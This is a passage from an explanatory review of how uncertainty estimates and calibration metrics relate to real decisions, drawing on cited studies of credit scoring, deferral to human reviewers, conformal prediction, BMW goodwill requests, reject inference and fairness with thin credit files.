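Model A's errors are easier to correct for. If the lender tuned its cut-off on past data, it would choose one between 20% and 40% and earn 200, the same as with model B. Tuning can make up for a calibration error that leaves the applicants in the right order. Calibration therefore matters most to users who use the probabilities as given, or whose costs change too often for tuning.

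### When a score ranks models as a decision would

Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, give this mismatch a formal definition. They consider a family of decisions that differ in one parameter θ, such as the relative cost of the two kinds of error. Write M(f) for a model's score when its forecasts are f, and U(f, θ) for the average result of someone who takes the best action according to those forecasts. The score is decision-aligned with the family if there are weights π(θ) and a strictly increasing function h such that, for every possible set of forecasts,

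h(M(f)) = −∫ U(f, θ) π(θ) dθ.

The score must be a rescaled version of the average loss across the family, for some weighting of its members. Schneider and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to requiring the score to rank any two models as the weighted average loss does, including ties.

The definition rules out calibration error for decisions that an organisation takes case by case. The total result of such decisions is the sum of the separate results, so changing one applicant's forecast helps or harms the lender regardless of what the model predicts for the others. The effect on calibration error, however, depends on the other forecasts in the same bin. For example, a bin might contain 20 borrowers, of whom three defaulted, a rate of 15%. If 19 of the forecasts average exactly 15%, raising the remaining one from 15% to 19% moves the bin's average to 15.2% and makes the calibration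 error worse. If those 19 forecasts add up to four percentage points less, the same change moves the average from 14.8% to 15% and removes the error. In both cases the lender now refuses that one borrower, which is good if the borrower would have defaulted and bad otherwise.

The same argument rules out two scores that researchers often use to judge deferral. The area under the retention curve measures how the error rate falls as a model defers its most uncertain cases, and error detection measures how well the uncertainty estimates separate wrong predictions from right ones. Both depend on how a case ranks among all the others.

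In some decisions, cases compete with each other, for instance when a lender can fund only the k best applicants. The separability argument doesn't apply there, but Schneider and colleagues show by counterexample that none of the usual scores is aligned with these decisions either. The scores cover every case, but the result depends only on the cases selected, so a model can improve its score by forecasting better for applicants at the bottom of the list without changing who gets a loan.

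Alignment is a strict standard because a single counterexample is enough for a score to fail it. A score that fails may still tend to pick good models, and experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

### The costs hidden in a score

For yes-or-no decisions, log-likelihood, the Brier score and accuracy all pass the test. The price is a hidden assumption about costs. Let c be the cost of a false alarm as a share of the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss, so that the right rule is to act when the probability exceeds c. For the lender, acting means refusing, and c is 1,000/6,000, or 1/6. Each score equals the average loss under a particular weighting of the possible values of c, a result that Schneider and colleagues take from earlier work by Buja and others:

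- accuracy puts all the weight on c = 0.5, where the two errors cost the same;
- the Brier score weights every c equally;
- log-likelihood has weights of 1/(c(1 − c)), which grow without limit as c approaches 0 or 1.

Log-likelihood therefore gives a decision with c = 0.01 about 25 times the weight of one with c = 0.5, and 14 times the weight of this lender's. At c = 0.01 a false alarm costs almost nothing compared with a miss, so acting on nearly everyone is close to optimal and a good probability estimate does little to improve the decision. The Brier score puts half its weight on values of c above 0.5, which would apply to a lender that loses more by refusing a good borrower than by accepting a defaulter.

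Schneider and colleagues call all three weightings pathological. That is fair for accuracy, whose weighting fits few operational decisions, but it seems too strong for the Brier score. Equal weights are reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the costs, though people who choose models for lending or maintenance usually know something about them.

Numerical forecasts have a similar problem when the user can abstain for a fixed penalty. Mean squared error ignores the forecast's uncertainty, so it suits only users who never abstain. Log-likelihood is suitable only if the predicted variances stay above some minimum, and even then it gives the most weight to cases where the penalty for abstaining is close to zero.

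They propose choosing the weights openly instead. A prior-weighted utility metric is the average loss on the right-hand side of the formula, with the family of decisions and their weighting stated. For yes-or-no decisions they use a Beta(2, 10) distribution, which peaks at c = 0.1. Its 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles correspond to misses that cost about 29, 5.8 and 1.7 times as much as false alarms, so the five-to-one ratio in the German credit data falls near the middle. These weights put the three models in a sensible order for the lender. The loss that better forecasts would have avoided is about 0.001 for model B, 0.009 for model A and 0.024 for model C, on a scale where the two error costs add up to 1.

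An organisation that knows its costs doesn't need the new metrics, because it can put all the weight on its actual costs, and the metric then becomes the cost. The new metrics are for people who publish benchmarks for users with different costs. Schneider and colleagues recommend that benchmark studies report metrics for at least two kinds of decision, state the weights, and include the conventional scores. They also advise against tuning the weights on data, since that would select weights that favour a particular model.

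### What the benchmark found

Schneider and colleagues trained ten models to predict yes-or-no outcomes and ten to predict numbers. The models ranged from linear and logistic regression to random forests, transformers and ensembles of neural networks. They tested each group on five public datasets. For each dataset, they drew 100 test splits, ranked the models by each score and by the results of the decisions, and compared the rankings.

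They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1 and is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ten models form 45 pairs, and without ties a τ of 0.8 means the rankings agree on 90% of them. At zero, choosing between two models by their scores is no better than tossing a coin. The table gives the lowest and highest of the five datasets' median τ values.

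| Decision | Log-likelihood | Calibration error | New metric for that decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.50 to 0.69 | 0.16 to 0.61 | 0.58 to 0.80 |
| Pick the best few, yes-or-no outcome | −0.24 to 0.55 | −0.29 to 0.43 | −0.11 to 1.00 |
| Predict a number or abstain | −0.48 to 0.81 | −0.08 to 0.44 | 0.33 to 0.92 |
| Pick the best few, numerical outcome | −0.18 to 0.72 | −0.53 to 0.34 | 0.81 to 0.96 |

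Conventional scores are decent guides for yes-or-no decisions. The Brier score's medians ranged from 0.45 to 0.72, and the new metric beat the best conventional score on each dataset by only 0.03 to 0.09. Even calibration error, which the theory excludes, had a positive median on all five datasets. A lender that only accepts or refuses applications could reasonably choose a model by its log-likelihood.

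The results were different for abstaining. On the wine-quality dataset, log-likelihood had a median τ of −0.48, which means that the model with the better score led to worse decisions in about three out of four pairs. This matters for deferral, where an organisation uses the uncertainty estimate itself to decide which cases a person should see.

These tests favored the new metrics, because Schneider and colleagues drew the cost parameters from the same weightings that define the metrics. They tested the effect of this by moving the true costs away from the assumed ones. When they shifted the peak for yes-or-no decisions from 10% to 20%, 50% and 90%, the metric's agreement fell somewhat but stayed among the highest.

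The results in the bottom row of the table are less trustworthy because their measure of a decision's success subtracts a penalty proportional to the variance the model itself predicted for the selected cases. A model can therefore raise this "utility" by understating its uncertainty, which would not in itself raise a real payoff. The second row is weak for a different reason, because the new metric came first on only three of the five datasets and was close to zero or negative on two.

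The new metric's lead narrowed further when the tests were extended to other kinds of outcomes. For outcomes with several categories, it tied with the Brier score. For forecasts of several numbers at once, the energy score, an established score for such forecasts, had a higher median, but its results varied more and were sometimes negative.

### Three case studies with real payoffs

The case studies are a better test because the payoffs come from outside the framework. In the first, a wind farm sells electricity a day ahead and settles any difference between its bid and its output at a separate balancing price. Schneider and colleagues used a published bidding rule that starts from the forecast output and adds or subtracts a margin, depending on which of the two prices the operator expects to be higher. The margin shrinks as the forecast becomes less certain, and when the uncertainty is too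 great, the operator may be better off not bidding. At 11 pm on 3 December 2024, bids based on most of the models incurred a penalty, while the variance from linear regression was high enough that the farm did not bid.

The study trained the ten models on data from a Belgian wind farm for June to November 2024, computed the payoffs for December, and resampled the December days 100 times.

| Score | Median τ | 5th to 95th percentile |
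|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | −0.16 | −0.47 to 0.25 |
| Expected calibration error | −0.24 | −0.51 to 0.12 |
| Mean squared error | 0.09 | −0.47 to 0.64 |
| New metric for abstaining | 0.16 | −0.16 to 0.38 |
| New metric for picking the best few | 0.16 | −0.11 to 0.42 |

Schneider and colleagues describe the new metrics as the only ones with stable positive agreement. Their medians are the highest, but every metric's range includes zero, including theirs, and a τ of 0.16 means that a metric orders only 58% of pairs the same way the payoffs do. All the resamples come from the same 31 days, so they don't measure how much the result would differ in another month. The study gives a good reason not to choose a bidding model by log-likelihood or calibration error, but only a weak reason to choose one by the new metrics.

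The credit approval study used two public datasets. It counted the loss as 75% of the credit line on a default and the forgone profit on a wrong refusal, so the right cut-off differed from customer to customer. Averaged over the two datasets, the new metric for yes-or-no decisions agreed best with the financial result, although its assumed costs matched one dataset poorly.

In the peer-to-peer lending study, an investor had 15,000 to lend and chose among the riskier loans on the Lending Club platform. The investor funded the loans with the highest predicted probability of repayment until the money ran out, and the payoff was the return on repaid loans minus the money lost on the others. The new metric for picking the best few was the second-best guide to this payoff, behind either a conventional score or the other new metric. This may be because the payoff also depends on each loan's size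 and terms, while the metric counts every good selection equally.

In all of these tests, Schneider and colleagues compared models with each other, and each user acted on the forecasts according to the costs. This design can show which score picks the better model, but not whether case-specific uncertainty beats a tuned fixed margin, because none of the rankings includes one. It also covers only forecasts that give a single distribution per case. No score in this section would distinguish between Anna and Ben, the two applicants with the same 12% risk but very different amounts of evidence, so these benchmarks don't test whether a model can identify which applicants are worth a review.

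### What calibration can guarantee

Another line of research keeps calibration as the goal but redefines it in terms of decisions. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced decision calibration, which requires forecasts to be right on average within each group of cases that lead to the same action. Formally, the average loss of a decision rule, calculated from the forecasts alone, must equal the average loss the rule actually produces. This must hold for every set of costs in a chosen class, and for every rule that would be optimal under one of those sets.

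If forecasts meet the condition, a user who follows the rule implied by their own costs is guaranteed to do at least as well as with the rule implied by any other costs in the class. The user is also guaranteed to know their average loss in advance, which is useful when outcomes arrive years later, as with loans.

The condition takes much less data to check than full calibration. If users choose among a limited number of actions, the amount of data needed grows polynomially with the number of outcomes, not exponentially. The correction algorithm repeatedly looks for the division of cases among actions with the largest average error, then shifts the forecasts in each group to remove that error.

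Zhao and colleagues tested this on images of skin lesions, using a network that chose among seven diagnoses with about 90% accuracy. In an example with two actions, treating or not treating, the actual loss was generally much greater than the loss the forecasts implied, but after correction the two nearly matched. Over 500 randomly generated sets of costs with three actions, the correction narrowed the gap between predicted and actual loss but improved the decisions themselves only slightly. It also narrowed the gap, though by less, with 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

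*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives a measure of how much miscalibration harms decisions. In its example, a forecaster predicts a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and 60% on the other half, but it rains on 20% and 80% of them, respectively. The calibration error is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% is no worse off, because the corrected forecasts would lead to the same choices.

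Hu and Wu define the loss for a given decision as the gain from replacing each forecast with the actual frequency of the outcome after that forecast. In the lending example, this loss is 200 for model A, whose 20% forecast would become 10%, and zero for model B. Calibration decision loss is the largest such loss over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. They prove that it is at least the square of the expected calibration error and at most twice that error. A calibration error of 0.05 therefore limits the loss to 10% of the range of payoffs, whoever uses the forecasts. For the lender, whose results range from −5,000 to 1,000, the limit is 600 per applicant, three times the loss from model A.

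Such a bound is useful to a company that sells forecasts to customers it knows little about. A lender with a known cut-off can do better by measuring its own loss. The bound is a maximum over all conceivable decisions, so it may be set by a decision that nobody faces.

Both guarantees are averages, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a hospital cannot use theirs to promise a particular patient a low expected loss. More importantly for model choice, neither guarantee concerns how informative the forecasts are. Model C never distinguishes between applicants, yet it satisfies decision calibration and has a calibration decision loss of zero. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) explains that this loss compares a model with a calibrated version of itself, and Model C is already calibrated.

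Calibration decision loss also cannot be estimated reliably from data, as Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*. If every case in a sample has a slightly different forecast, each forecast occurs only once, and the observed frequency of the outcome for that forecast is either 0 or 1. With hindsight, one could then improve every decision. They construct a perfectly calibrated model whose measured loss is at least 1/9 in a sample of any size, although its true loss is zero.

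Their solution is for users to round each forecast to a coarser grid before acting on it, so that many cases share the same value and the frequencies become meaningful. The best number of ordinary bins grows with the cube root of the sample size, so 1,000 cases support about ten. Bairaktari and colleagues propose a measure with softer bins that needs less data for the same precision and still limits the user's loss. A lender with a few thousand past loans cannot use them to verify the difference between a 12.1% and a 12.4% forecast.

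### When new cases differ from old ones

Every score and guarantee so far assumes that new cases resemble the ones used for testing. This assumption may fail under data shift, when new cases differ from the data used to build the model.

The conformal interval from the first section, for example, extended 12 units on either side of a demand forecast because about 90% of past errors were no larger than that. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution and then double in size, perhaps because a competitor opens nearby. The same interval now contains demand only about 59% of the time. If the spread of the errors stays the same but average demand rises by 12 units and the forecast doesn't change, coverage drops to about 50%. Nearly all the misses are then shortages, which usually cost more than surpluses.

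A tuned fixed margin fails in the same way, because it also comes from past errors. Case-specific estimates could do better if the model assigns higher uncertainty to unfamiliar inputs. Whether it does depends on how it produces the estimates.

Thuy and Benoit (2023), in *Explainability through Uncertainty*, tested it on student records from online courses. They trained neural networks on 2,000 students of an introductory MIT programming course from autumn 2012 to predict who would earn a certificate. They applied the networks to other students on that course, the following term's students, and students on a Harvard course about heroes in ancient Greece. They compared a standard network, Monte Carlo dropout with 128 runs per student, and an ensemble of ten networks. The table shows each method's accuracy before any deferral.

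| Test data | Standard network | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same course, same term | 88.2% | 87.8% | 88.5% |
| Same course, next term | 63.9% | 84.4% | 84.9% |
| Different course, next term | 27.9% | 45.1% | 31.0% |

As the data moved further from the training data, the standard network became more confident, while the other two became less confident because the predictions from their runs or member networks differed more. A single standard network lacks this signal.

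Thuy and Benoit then passed the students with the most uncertain predictions to a hypothetical human expert and tracked the accuracy on the rest. They also counted a decision as correct if the system kept a right prediction or passed on a wrong one. With no shift, the share of correct decisions was highest when the system passed on nobody, and the three methods performed alike. For the next term's students, dropout and the ensemble again did best when they passed on nobody, while the standard network did best when it passed on half.

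On the Greek heroes course, the standard network's uncertainty was exactly zero for many students, so the choice of whom to defer was random and accuracy on the rest never improved. The ensemble reached 95% accuracy after deferring 95% of the students, and dropout reached 80%. Both handled the largest share of students correctly at a deferral rate of 80%, with a share of 0.80 for the ensemble and 0.63 for dropout.

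These numbers support deferral less than they first appear to. For the next term's students, most of the improvement came from averaging several networks, which raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points before anyone used an uncertainty estimate. Under the large shift, the ensemble got 69% of students wrong, so deferring on every student would have counted as correct for 69% of them by this measure. A fixed rule such as "don't use this model on a new course" would have provided most of the benefit. The estimates did provide a warning for someone who didn't know that the data had changed, and that is probably their main value under a large shift.

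The study covers one type of network and one example of each kind of shift, and it doesn't include the cost of the expert's time or allow for the expert's mistakes. It also leaves out any limit on how many cases can be deferred to the expert. If a lender's applicants change during a recession and the model suddenly refers 80% of applications, the underwriters can't review them all, so the lender needs a plan for that situation as well as an uncertainty estimate.

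### Whether error bars leave out what matters

Recht (2026) raises the broader objection that the uncertainty in a model's output is only a small part of the uncertainty in a decision. *Unimaginative Uncertainty*, Recht's notes from a graduate seminar on forecasting, responds to the economist Charles Manski, who has criticised government officials for publishing forecasts without uncertainty estimates. Manski wants the US Congressional Budget Office, for example, to report the 10% and 90% quantiles of possible outcomes.

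Recht complains that quantifying uncertainty has come to mean little more than adding a prediction interval. The interval's probability depends on modelling choices that nobody can verify, and it doesn't account for the chance that those choices are wrong. He suspects that some forecasters like intervals because a probabilistic forecast can never be plainly wrong. He also doubts that an interval around a forecast of economic growth would change any policy. He thinks people want an analysis of what to do if the forecast's story turns out to be false. He adds that only a couple of the sources of uncertainty on Manski's list can be quantified at all, and that a good engineer will simply double their error bars.

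The best reply to Recht is that his main examples are forecasts of national economies, where each decision is nearly unique. A shop that orders 599 products every week can count how often demand exceeded the 90% quantile and add up what the resulting orders cost, without verifying the modelling choices behind the interval. If the interval lowers the cost of ordering over many weeks, it is worth using even if its assumptions are doubtful. Recht accepts that a forecast can help people decide whether to carry an umbrella, which is also a repeated decision. His engineer's factor of two is a fixed margin, so a test on past data can show whether an interval improves on it.

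A planner who receives a point forecast without an interval still has to rely on doubtful assumptions, because any margin they choose, including zero, implies a view about how wrong the forecast may be.

The reply is weaker where feedback is slow or rare. The shop learns within a week whether it ordered too much, but a lender may wait years to learn whether its default probabilities were right, and a maintenance team may see only a handful of failures of a given part. The economy or the way the machines are used can change before there are enough records to identify a bad interval. Recht's advice to prepare for a forecast being wrong is then more useful than a more precise probability. A lender could hold capital in case a whole group of similar loans defaults together, or set in advance the default rate at which it will stop using the model.

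## Tests on past data in credit scoring and other approvals

Because loans last for years, a lender usually starts by testing a new decision rule on past applications. This is quick and puts no money at risk, but the results depend on the lender's assumptions about the cost of a review and about applicants whose outcomes it never saw.

### From a score to a profit

A scoring model, or scorecard, gives each applicant a probability of default, and the lender's policy sets out how to act on it. With one cut-off, the lender accepts everyone below it and refuses everyone else. The lender can calculate the cut-off from its costs, as in the earlier example with the 16.7% limit, or set it to accept a fixed share of applicants. With two cut-offs, the lender can also refer everyone between them to an underwriter. Staff sometimes overrule the score, for instance by refusing an applicant who has a court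 judgment for debt.

To compare policies, a study needs a profit for each loan. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, calculate the average profit on a loan of A at interest rate i as

(1 − p) × A(1 + i) + p × A(1 + i)(1 − L) − A,

where p is the default rate among accepted applicants and L is the share of the debt that the lender loses on a default. They assume an average loan of $375 and an average interest rate of 17.33%. If the lender loses half the debt on each default, it earns about $21 per loan at a default rate of 20% and breaks even at 29.5%.

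Only the defaults in this calculation come from the lender's records. The loan terms come from statistics on the US consumer loan market, while the borrowers were customers of Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Of the loans in the data that Monedo made under its normal policy, 39% went bad (the borrower fell at least three months behind). On the assumed terms, loans with that bad rate would lose an average of about $21 each. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing two policies than for predicting what either would earn.

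Many studies simplify further by giving every default the same cost. Xia et al. object to this in *From credit scoring to regulatory scoring*, because losses vary with the amount lent and the interest rate. A more accurate model may not be more profitable, so Verbraken, Bravo and colleagues build expected profits and losses into the measure that a lender uses to choose a model (*Development and application of consumer credit scoring models using profit-based classification measures*).

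### Letting the model decline to decide

Xu, Kou and Ergu (2025), in *Profit-based uncertainty estimation with application to credit scoring*, apply the same idea to uncertainty. They evaluate three widely used uncertainty methods for neural networks on several credit datasets, then propose two measures of how uncertain the profit is, one for lenders whose errors have a fixed cost and one for costs that vary from loan to loan. A rejection mechanism uses these measures to identify applications that the model should not decide. (In this literature, "rejection" means that the model makes no decision, not that the lender refuses the loan.) In their abstract, they report higher profits than with existing methods and say that the result holds up when the assumed costs change, but they do not give the size of the gain.

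Measuring uncertainty in money instead of probability can change the order in which an underwriter reviews applicants, but only if the loans differ. Suppose repeated runs of a network put an applicant's default probability at 10%, give or take 5 percentage points. If a repaid loan earns 1,000 and a default loses 5,000, the expected profit is 400, give or take 300. When every loan has these payoffs, ranking applicants by the spread in profit gives the same order as ranking them by the spread in probability. A loan ten times as large with the same default estimate has ten times the spread in profit, so an underwriter would see it first. That is sensible, but a lender could get some of the same benefit by reviewing all large loans near the cut-off.

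Any gain from a rejection mechanism also depends on how the study accounts for the rejected applications. Suppose a lender has 100 loans that earn 800 each and 100 that earn 100 each. If the model declines to decide the second group and nobody else approves them, the average profit on the remaining loans rises from 450 to 800, but the total falls from 90,000 to 80,000. If the study instead assumes that a reviewer resolves every rejected case correctly and at no cost, more rejection always looks better. A fair test has to include the cost of review and the reviewer's mistakes. It also has to compare the mechanism with a simple alternative, such as a fixed band around the cut-off.

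Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, do include the cost of human review. One of their 15 datasets covers 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, 22% of whom defaulted. They set the cost of a missed default at 10, a false alarm at 1 and a review at 0.5. On this dataset, a rule based on conformal prediction lowered the expected loss by 13.6% compared with a single cut-off chosen for those costs.

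Their rule sets the conformal error limit separately for people who default and people who repay. Suppose 90% of past defaulters had a predicted default probability of at least 8%, and 90% of past repayers had one of at most 45%. The prediction set then includes "defaults" for any new applicant at 8% or more, and "repays" for any applicant at 45% or less. For applicants from 8% to 45%, the set includes both outcomes, and the rule refers them to a reviewer.

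This is a fixed band of predicted probability that doesn't depend on how much evidence is behind an applicant's number, so Anna and Ben, who both have a risk of 12%, would both go to review. The 13.6% therefore measures the benefit of having a review option, but it doesn't show whether case-specific uncertainty would add to it.

A lender could also set the review band directly from the costs, without conformal prediction. If the probabilities are right and the reviewer makes no mistakes, Chow's rule is to accept applicants with a default probability below 5%, refuse those above 50% and review the rest. The closest competing method in the benchmark refers cases in which neither outcome is probable enough, so its band is centred on 50%. That suits a lender whose two errors cost the same, but here a missed default costs ten times as much as a false alarm.

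The comparison with the single cut-off is unclear because Singh and colleagues describe that cut-off both as tuned on held-out data and as equal to 1/11, the value that the costs imply. A cut-off fixed at 1/11 does badly if a model's probabilities are systematically too high or too low, whereas the conformal limits adjust for such errors because they are set from past cases. Some of the gain could therefore come from correcting poor calibration. The averages across all 15 datasets are also hard to interpret. The paper reports a saving of 38.6%, from 0.510 to 0.313 per case, but its summary table lists the single cut-off's average cost as 0.340, which would make the saving about 8%.

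Reviewer errors matter even more. According to Singh and colleagues, the savings disappear once the reviewer is wrong in about 18% of cases. With their costs, the band worth reviewing shrinks from 5–50% to about 7–21% if the reviewer misjudges 10% of applicants who would repay and 10% of those who would default. At an error rate of about 22%, no applicant is worth reviewing. Even a good underwriter may not be accurate enough, because they cannot foresee an applicant losing their job.

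Users can also misread the coverage guarantee when a conformal set determines who gets a review. Johansson, Sönströd and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence Classifiers with Guaranteed Accuracy or Precision*, tested plain conformal prediction on the German credit data. With a random forest at the 95% level, the sets contained 1.73 outcomes on average. If none were empty, about 73% of applicants got both outcomes and only 27% got a usable prediction. A set with both outcomes cannot be wrong, so all the errors, about 5% of all applicants, fall among that 27%. A lender that decided those cases automatically would then be wrong on about 19% of them.

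Johansson and colleagues propose ranking a batch of cases by confidence and estimating the error rate among those above a chosen limit. On the German data, these estimates were nearly perfect whatever share of cases was rejected, while the model's raw probabilities overstated its accuracy. A lender could use this method if it decides applications in batches, but not if it answers each applicant immediately.

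### Goodwill requests at BMW

Other kinds of approval can be easier to test. When a car breaks down after its warranty has expired, the owner can ask the manufacturer for a goodwill payment. At BMW, experts decide what share of the labour and parts costs to cover, in steps of ten percentage points. In *Conformalized prescriptive machine learning for uncertainty-aware automated decision making*, Haas and Hüllermeier (2024) used 15,397 past requests from one of BMW's national sales organisations to work out which decisions a model could take over.

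The model first predicts whether an expert would pay nothing, part of the cost or all of it. For partial payments, a second stage predicts the percentage. Conformal prediction produces a set of plausible answers at the first stage and an interval at the second. The system sends the request to an expert if the set is empty or too large, or if the interval is too wide.

The table shows how often the automatic decisions matched those of the experts, on 1,540 requests that the model had not seen in training.

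| Share decided automatically | Labour | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91.9% | 90.2% |
| about 80% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| about 70% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| about 50% | 99.4% | 99.1% |

For labour, full automation would have produced about 124 decisions that differed from the expert's, while automating 69% of requests produced about 23. Referring the other 477 requests therefore avoided roughly 100 mismatches. About one in five of the referred requests would have been a mismatch, compared with one in 46 of those the model decided. Referring these requests is cheaper than full automation if a mismatch costs more than about five reviews. Haas and Hüllermeier don't estimate either cost.

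Haas and Hüllermeier also acknowledge that agreement with an expert is an imperfect standard. No goodwill payment is objectively correct, and the experts seem to choose 50% payments too often, perhaps as a default. The results in the table are probably a little optimistic, because Haas and Hüllermeier used the same 1,540 requests to pick the best trade-offs from 1,000 random combinations of settings.

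The table compares conformal prediction with automating everything, so it doesn't show whether conformal prediction beats a simpler way of choosing which requests to refer. The first stage outputs a number from 1 (pay nothing) to 3 (pay in full). With many of the settings tested, an expert gets the request when this number is too far from 1, 2 or 3. This is another fixed band, and BMW could tune its width directly. The second stage does use case-specific uncertainty, because its intervals vary in width from request to request.

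Requests that ended in no payment were the easiest to automate. Haas and Hüllermeier see this as a possible advantage because these decisions carry the least financial risk for the company. Customers might disagree if the system turned people down immediately and made those with a better case wait.

### Applicants who never got the loan

BMW's records contain an expert's decision on every request, but a lender's records cannot show whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The model learns only from applicants whom an earlier policy accepted, and a test on past data usually covers only those applicants too. The model and the test are therefore biased in the same direction, so the test may not reveal the model's flaws.

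The data from Monedo show how large the gap can be. They include 39,579 accepted applications, 18,047 refused ones, and 1,967 that the company approved at random. Of the randomly approved loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of those approved under the normal policy. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, a test on accepted applicants predicted that about 1.4% of a scorecard's future borrowers would default, but the true figure was 21%.

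Tests of deferral have the same weakness. The German and Taiwanese datasets record whether each customer paid, so they can include only people who had already received credit. The applicants a model should be least certain about, such as those who resemble no past customer, are likely to be missing. If so, the tests can't measure how well an uncertainty estimate recognises them.

Approving some applicants at random is the cleanest solution, but it is expensive. With the loan terms that Kozodoi and colleagues assume and a loss of half the debt on each default, a lender would lose about $80 per loan, or $158,000 in total, on a random sample like Monedo's. Lenders more often use reject inference, which covers methods for guessing the missing outcomes.

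Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, criticise the assumption, common in these methods, that refused applicants behave like accepted ones with similar records. This is most plausible if the lender based its refusals only on recorded information. If an underwriter refused someone because of a remark on the phone, an accepted applicant with an identical file is a poor guide to how that person would have repaid. Ribeiro and Raimundo infer outcomes only for refused applicants who closely resemble accepted ones. In their tests on two large datasets, reject inference generally involved a trade-off between a standard accuracy measure and measures that take refused applicants into account.

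The gains from better training are modest. Kozodoi and colleagues compared nine ways of correcting a scorecard for the missing outcomes of refused applicants, and only four ranked better on average than ignoring those applicants. Treating them all as defaulters was the worst. Their own method, which adds guessed outcomes only for carefully selected applicants, reduced the share of bad loans among those accepted from 23.9% to 22.1%.

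They got more from correcting the test. Their Bayesian evaluation gives each refused applicant a default probability, usually from the scorecard the lender used at the time. It then randomly draws an outcome for each, calculates how the new scorecard would have performed, and averages the results over many draws. Suppose a new scorecard would accept 100 people, of whom the lender previously accepted 70 and refused 30. Seven of the 70 defaulted, so a test on them alone gives a default rate of 10%. If the old scorecard gave each of the other 30 a default probability of 40%, the draws add 12 defaults on average, and the estimate rises to 19%.

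On the randomly approved loans from Monedo, the typical error in predicting the share of bad loans fell from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. To put a value on this, Kozodoi and colleagues considered a hypothetical lender that uses the estimates to choose an acceptance rate between 10% and 50%. Bayesian evaluation raised the return by up to 5.67 cents per dollar lent. The gain was largest when the lender lost 40% to 80% of the debt on a default. It shrank towards zero for very small and very large losses, where every method recommended the same acceptance rate.

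The exact amount is doubtful. The paper also reports a gain of $29.27 per loan when the lender loses half the debt, but 5.67% of a $375 loan is $21.26. A gain is still plausible, since a lender that badly underestimates its defaults will accept too many people.

This gain comes from uncertainty about the scorecard as a whole, not about any one applicant. The lender still ranks applicants by a single probability and applies the same cut-off to all, so Bayesian evaluation is in effect a better way to tune a fixed cut-off. A study that compares case-specific uncertainty estimates with a cut-off tuned only on accepted applicants may therefore attribute to those estimates a saving that better tuning would also have achieved.

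### Thin files and fairness

Uncertainty varies across applicants. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied US mortgage applicants using a panel of credit reports on 50 million people. Refused applicants had no mortgage repayments to observe, so they checked whether these applicants later fell behind on other debts, such as car loans and credit cards. More than 90% of the applicants had at least one other loan or card.

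In one study, a widely used credit score had an AUC 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for the rest. The AUC is the probability that the score ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repays. Using separate models for each group or giving the smaller group more weight in training barely narrowed the gap. Differences in the credit files, including short histories and few accounts, explained about half of it. For these applicants, the lender needs more information rather than a more advanced model of the same data.

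A noisy score can lead to refusals even if the lender has no rule against uncertainty. Suppose 20% of a group default and the lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 16.7%. A reliable borrower with a detailed file might get an estimate of 8% and a loan. With a thin file, the best estimate stays close to the group's average, perhaps at 18%, and the lender refuses. If the group's default rate were 10%, the same noise would help risky borrowers by keeping their estimates close to 10%. Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores equally precise for all groups would remove up to half of the disparity in mortgage approvals. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would correct refusals that were inefficient for the lender too.

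A rule that refuses applicants because their estimates are uncertain, like the worst-case rule that turned Ben down, would add to this disadvantage. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unequal Uncertainty* that referral, though gentler, can also be unfair. In their hypothetical example, a lender hides the model's prediction from the loan officer whenever it is too uncertain. Under-represented applicants are more likely to have noisy or incomplete records, so more of them would face a slower process that depends on which officer they get. They think this could be indirect discrimination under UK equality law, even though the threshold is the same for everyone. They prefer to show the officer the prediction with a warning, but they say it is uncertain whether this leads to better decisions.

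One defence of referral is that the lender would otherwise have refused some of the applicants it reviews. With the costs from the Taiwanese example, the single cut-off is an estimated default risk of about 9%, and the lender reviews everyone between 5% and 50%. An applicant at 7% now waits for a loan that the lender would have approved immediately, but an applicant at 18% gets a review instead of an automatic refusal. Thin files pull estimates towards the average, so a band like this will include many applicants whom the lender would otherwise have refused.

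Some evidence from other fields supports this defence. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes a method that refers decisions that may be unfair as well as those that are uncertain. In a test on reoffending data from Wisconsin, the method narrowed the differences in error rates between demographic groups, and narrowed them further when the researchers set it to refer suspect cases more readily. However, reoffending data can't show how loan officers would treat the applicants referred to them.

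The value of a second look depends mainly on what the underwriter can find out. An underwriter who only rereads the same thin file adds no information to the model's estimate and may add personal bias. One who asks for bank statements or proof of rent payments may learn that Ben's risk is 2% rather than 22%. This would fit Blattner and Nelson's finding that the problem lies largely in the data, although their estimate assumes equally precise scores and does not measure what underwriters achieve. They add that the disadvantage can perpetuate itself, because someone who cannot borrow today has less credit history to show the next lender.

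## Tests on past data in demand forecasting and stock control

A shop's records are easier to learn from than a lender's, because the shop knows within days what it sold and a researcher can test a new ordering rule on years of past sales. But case-specific uncertainty estimates have to improve on a stronger baseline than in lending, because the standard way of turning a forecast into an order already includes a margin for forecast error.

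### From a forecast to an order

Two delays determine how far ahead a shop has to plan. The lead time is the wait between placing an order and receiving it, and the review period is the time between chances to order. Suppose a shop orders every seven days and deliveries take two. Today's order arrives in two days and the next one in nine, so the stock on hand plus today's order has to last nine days.

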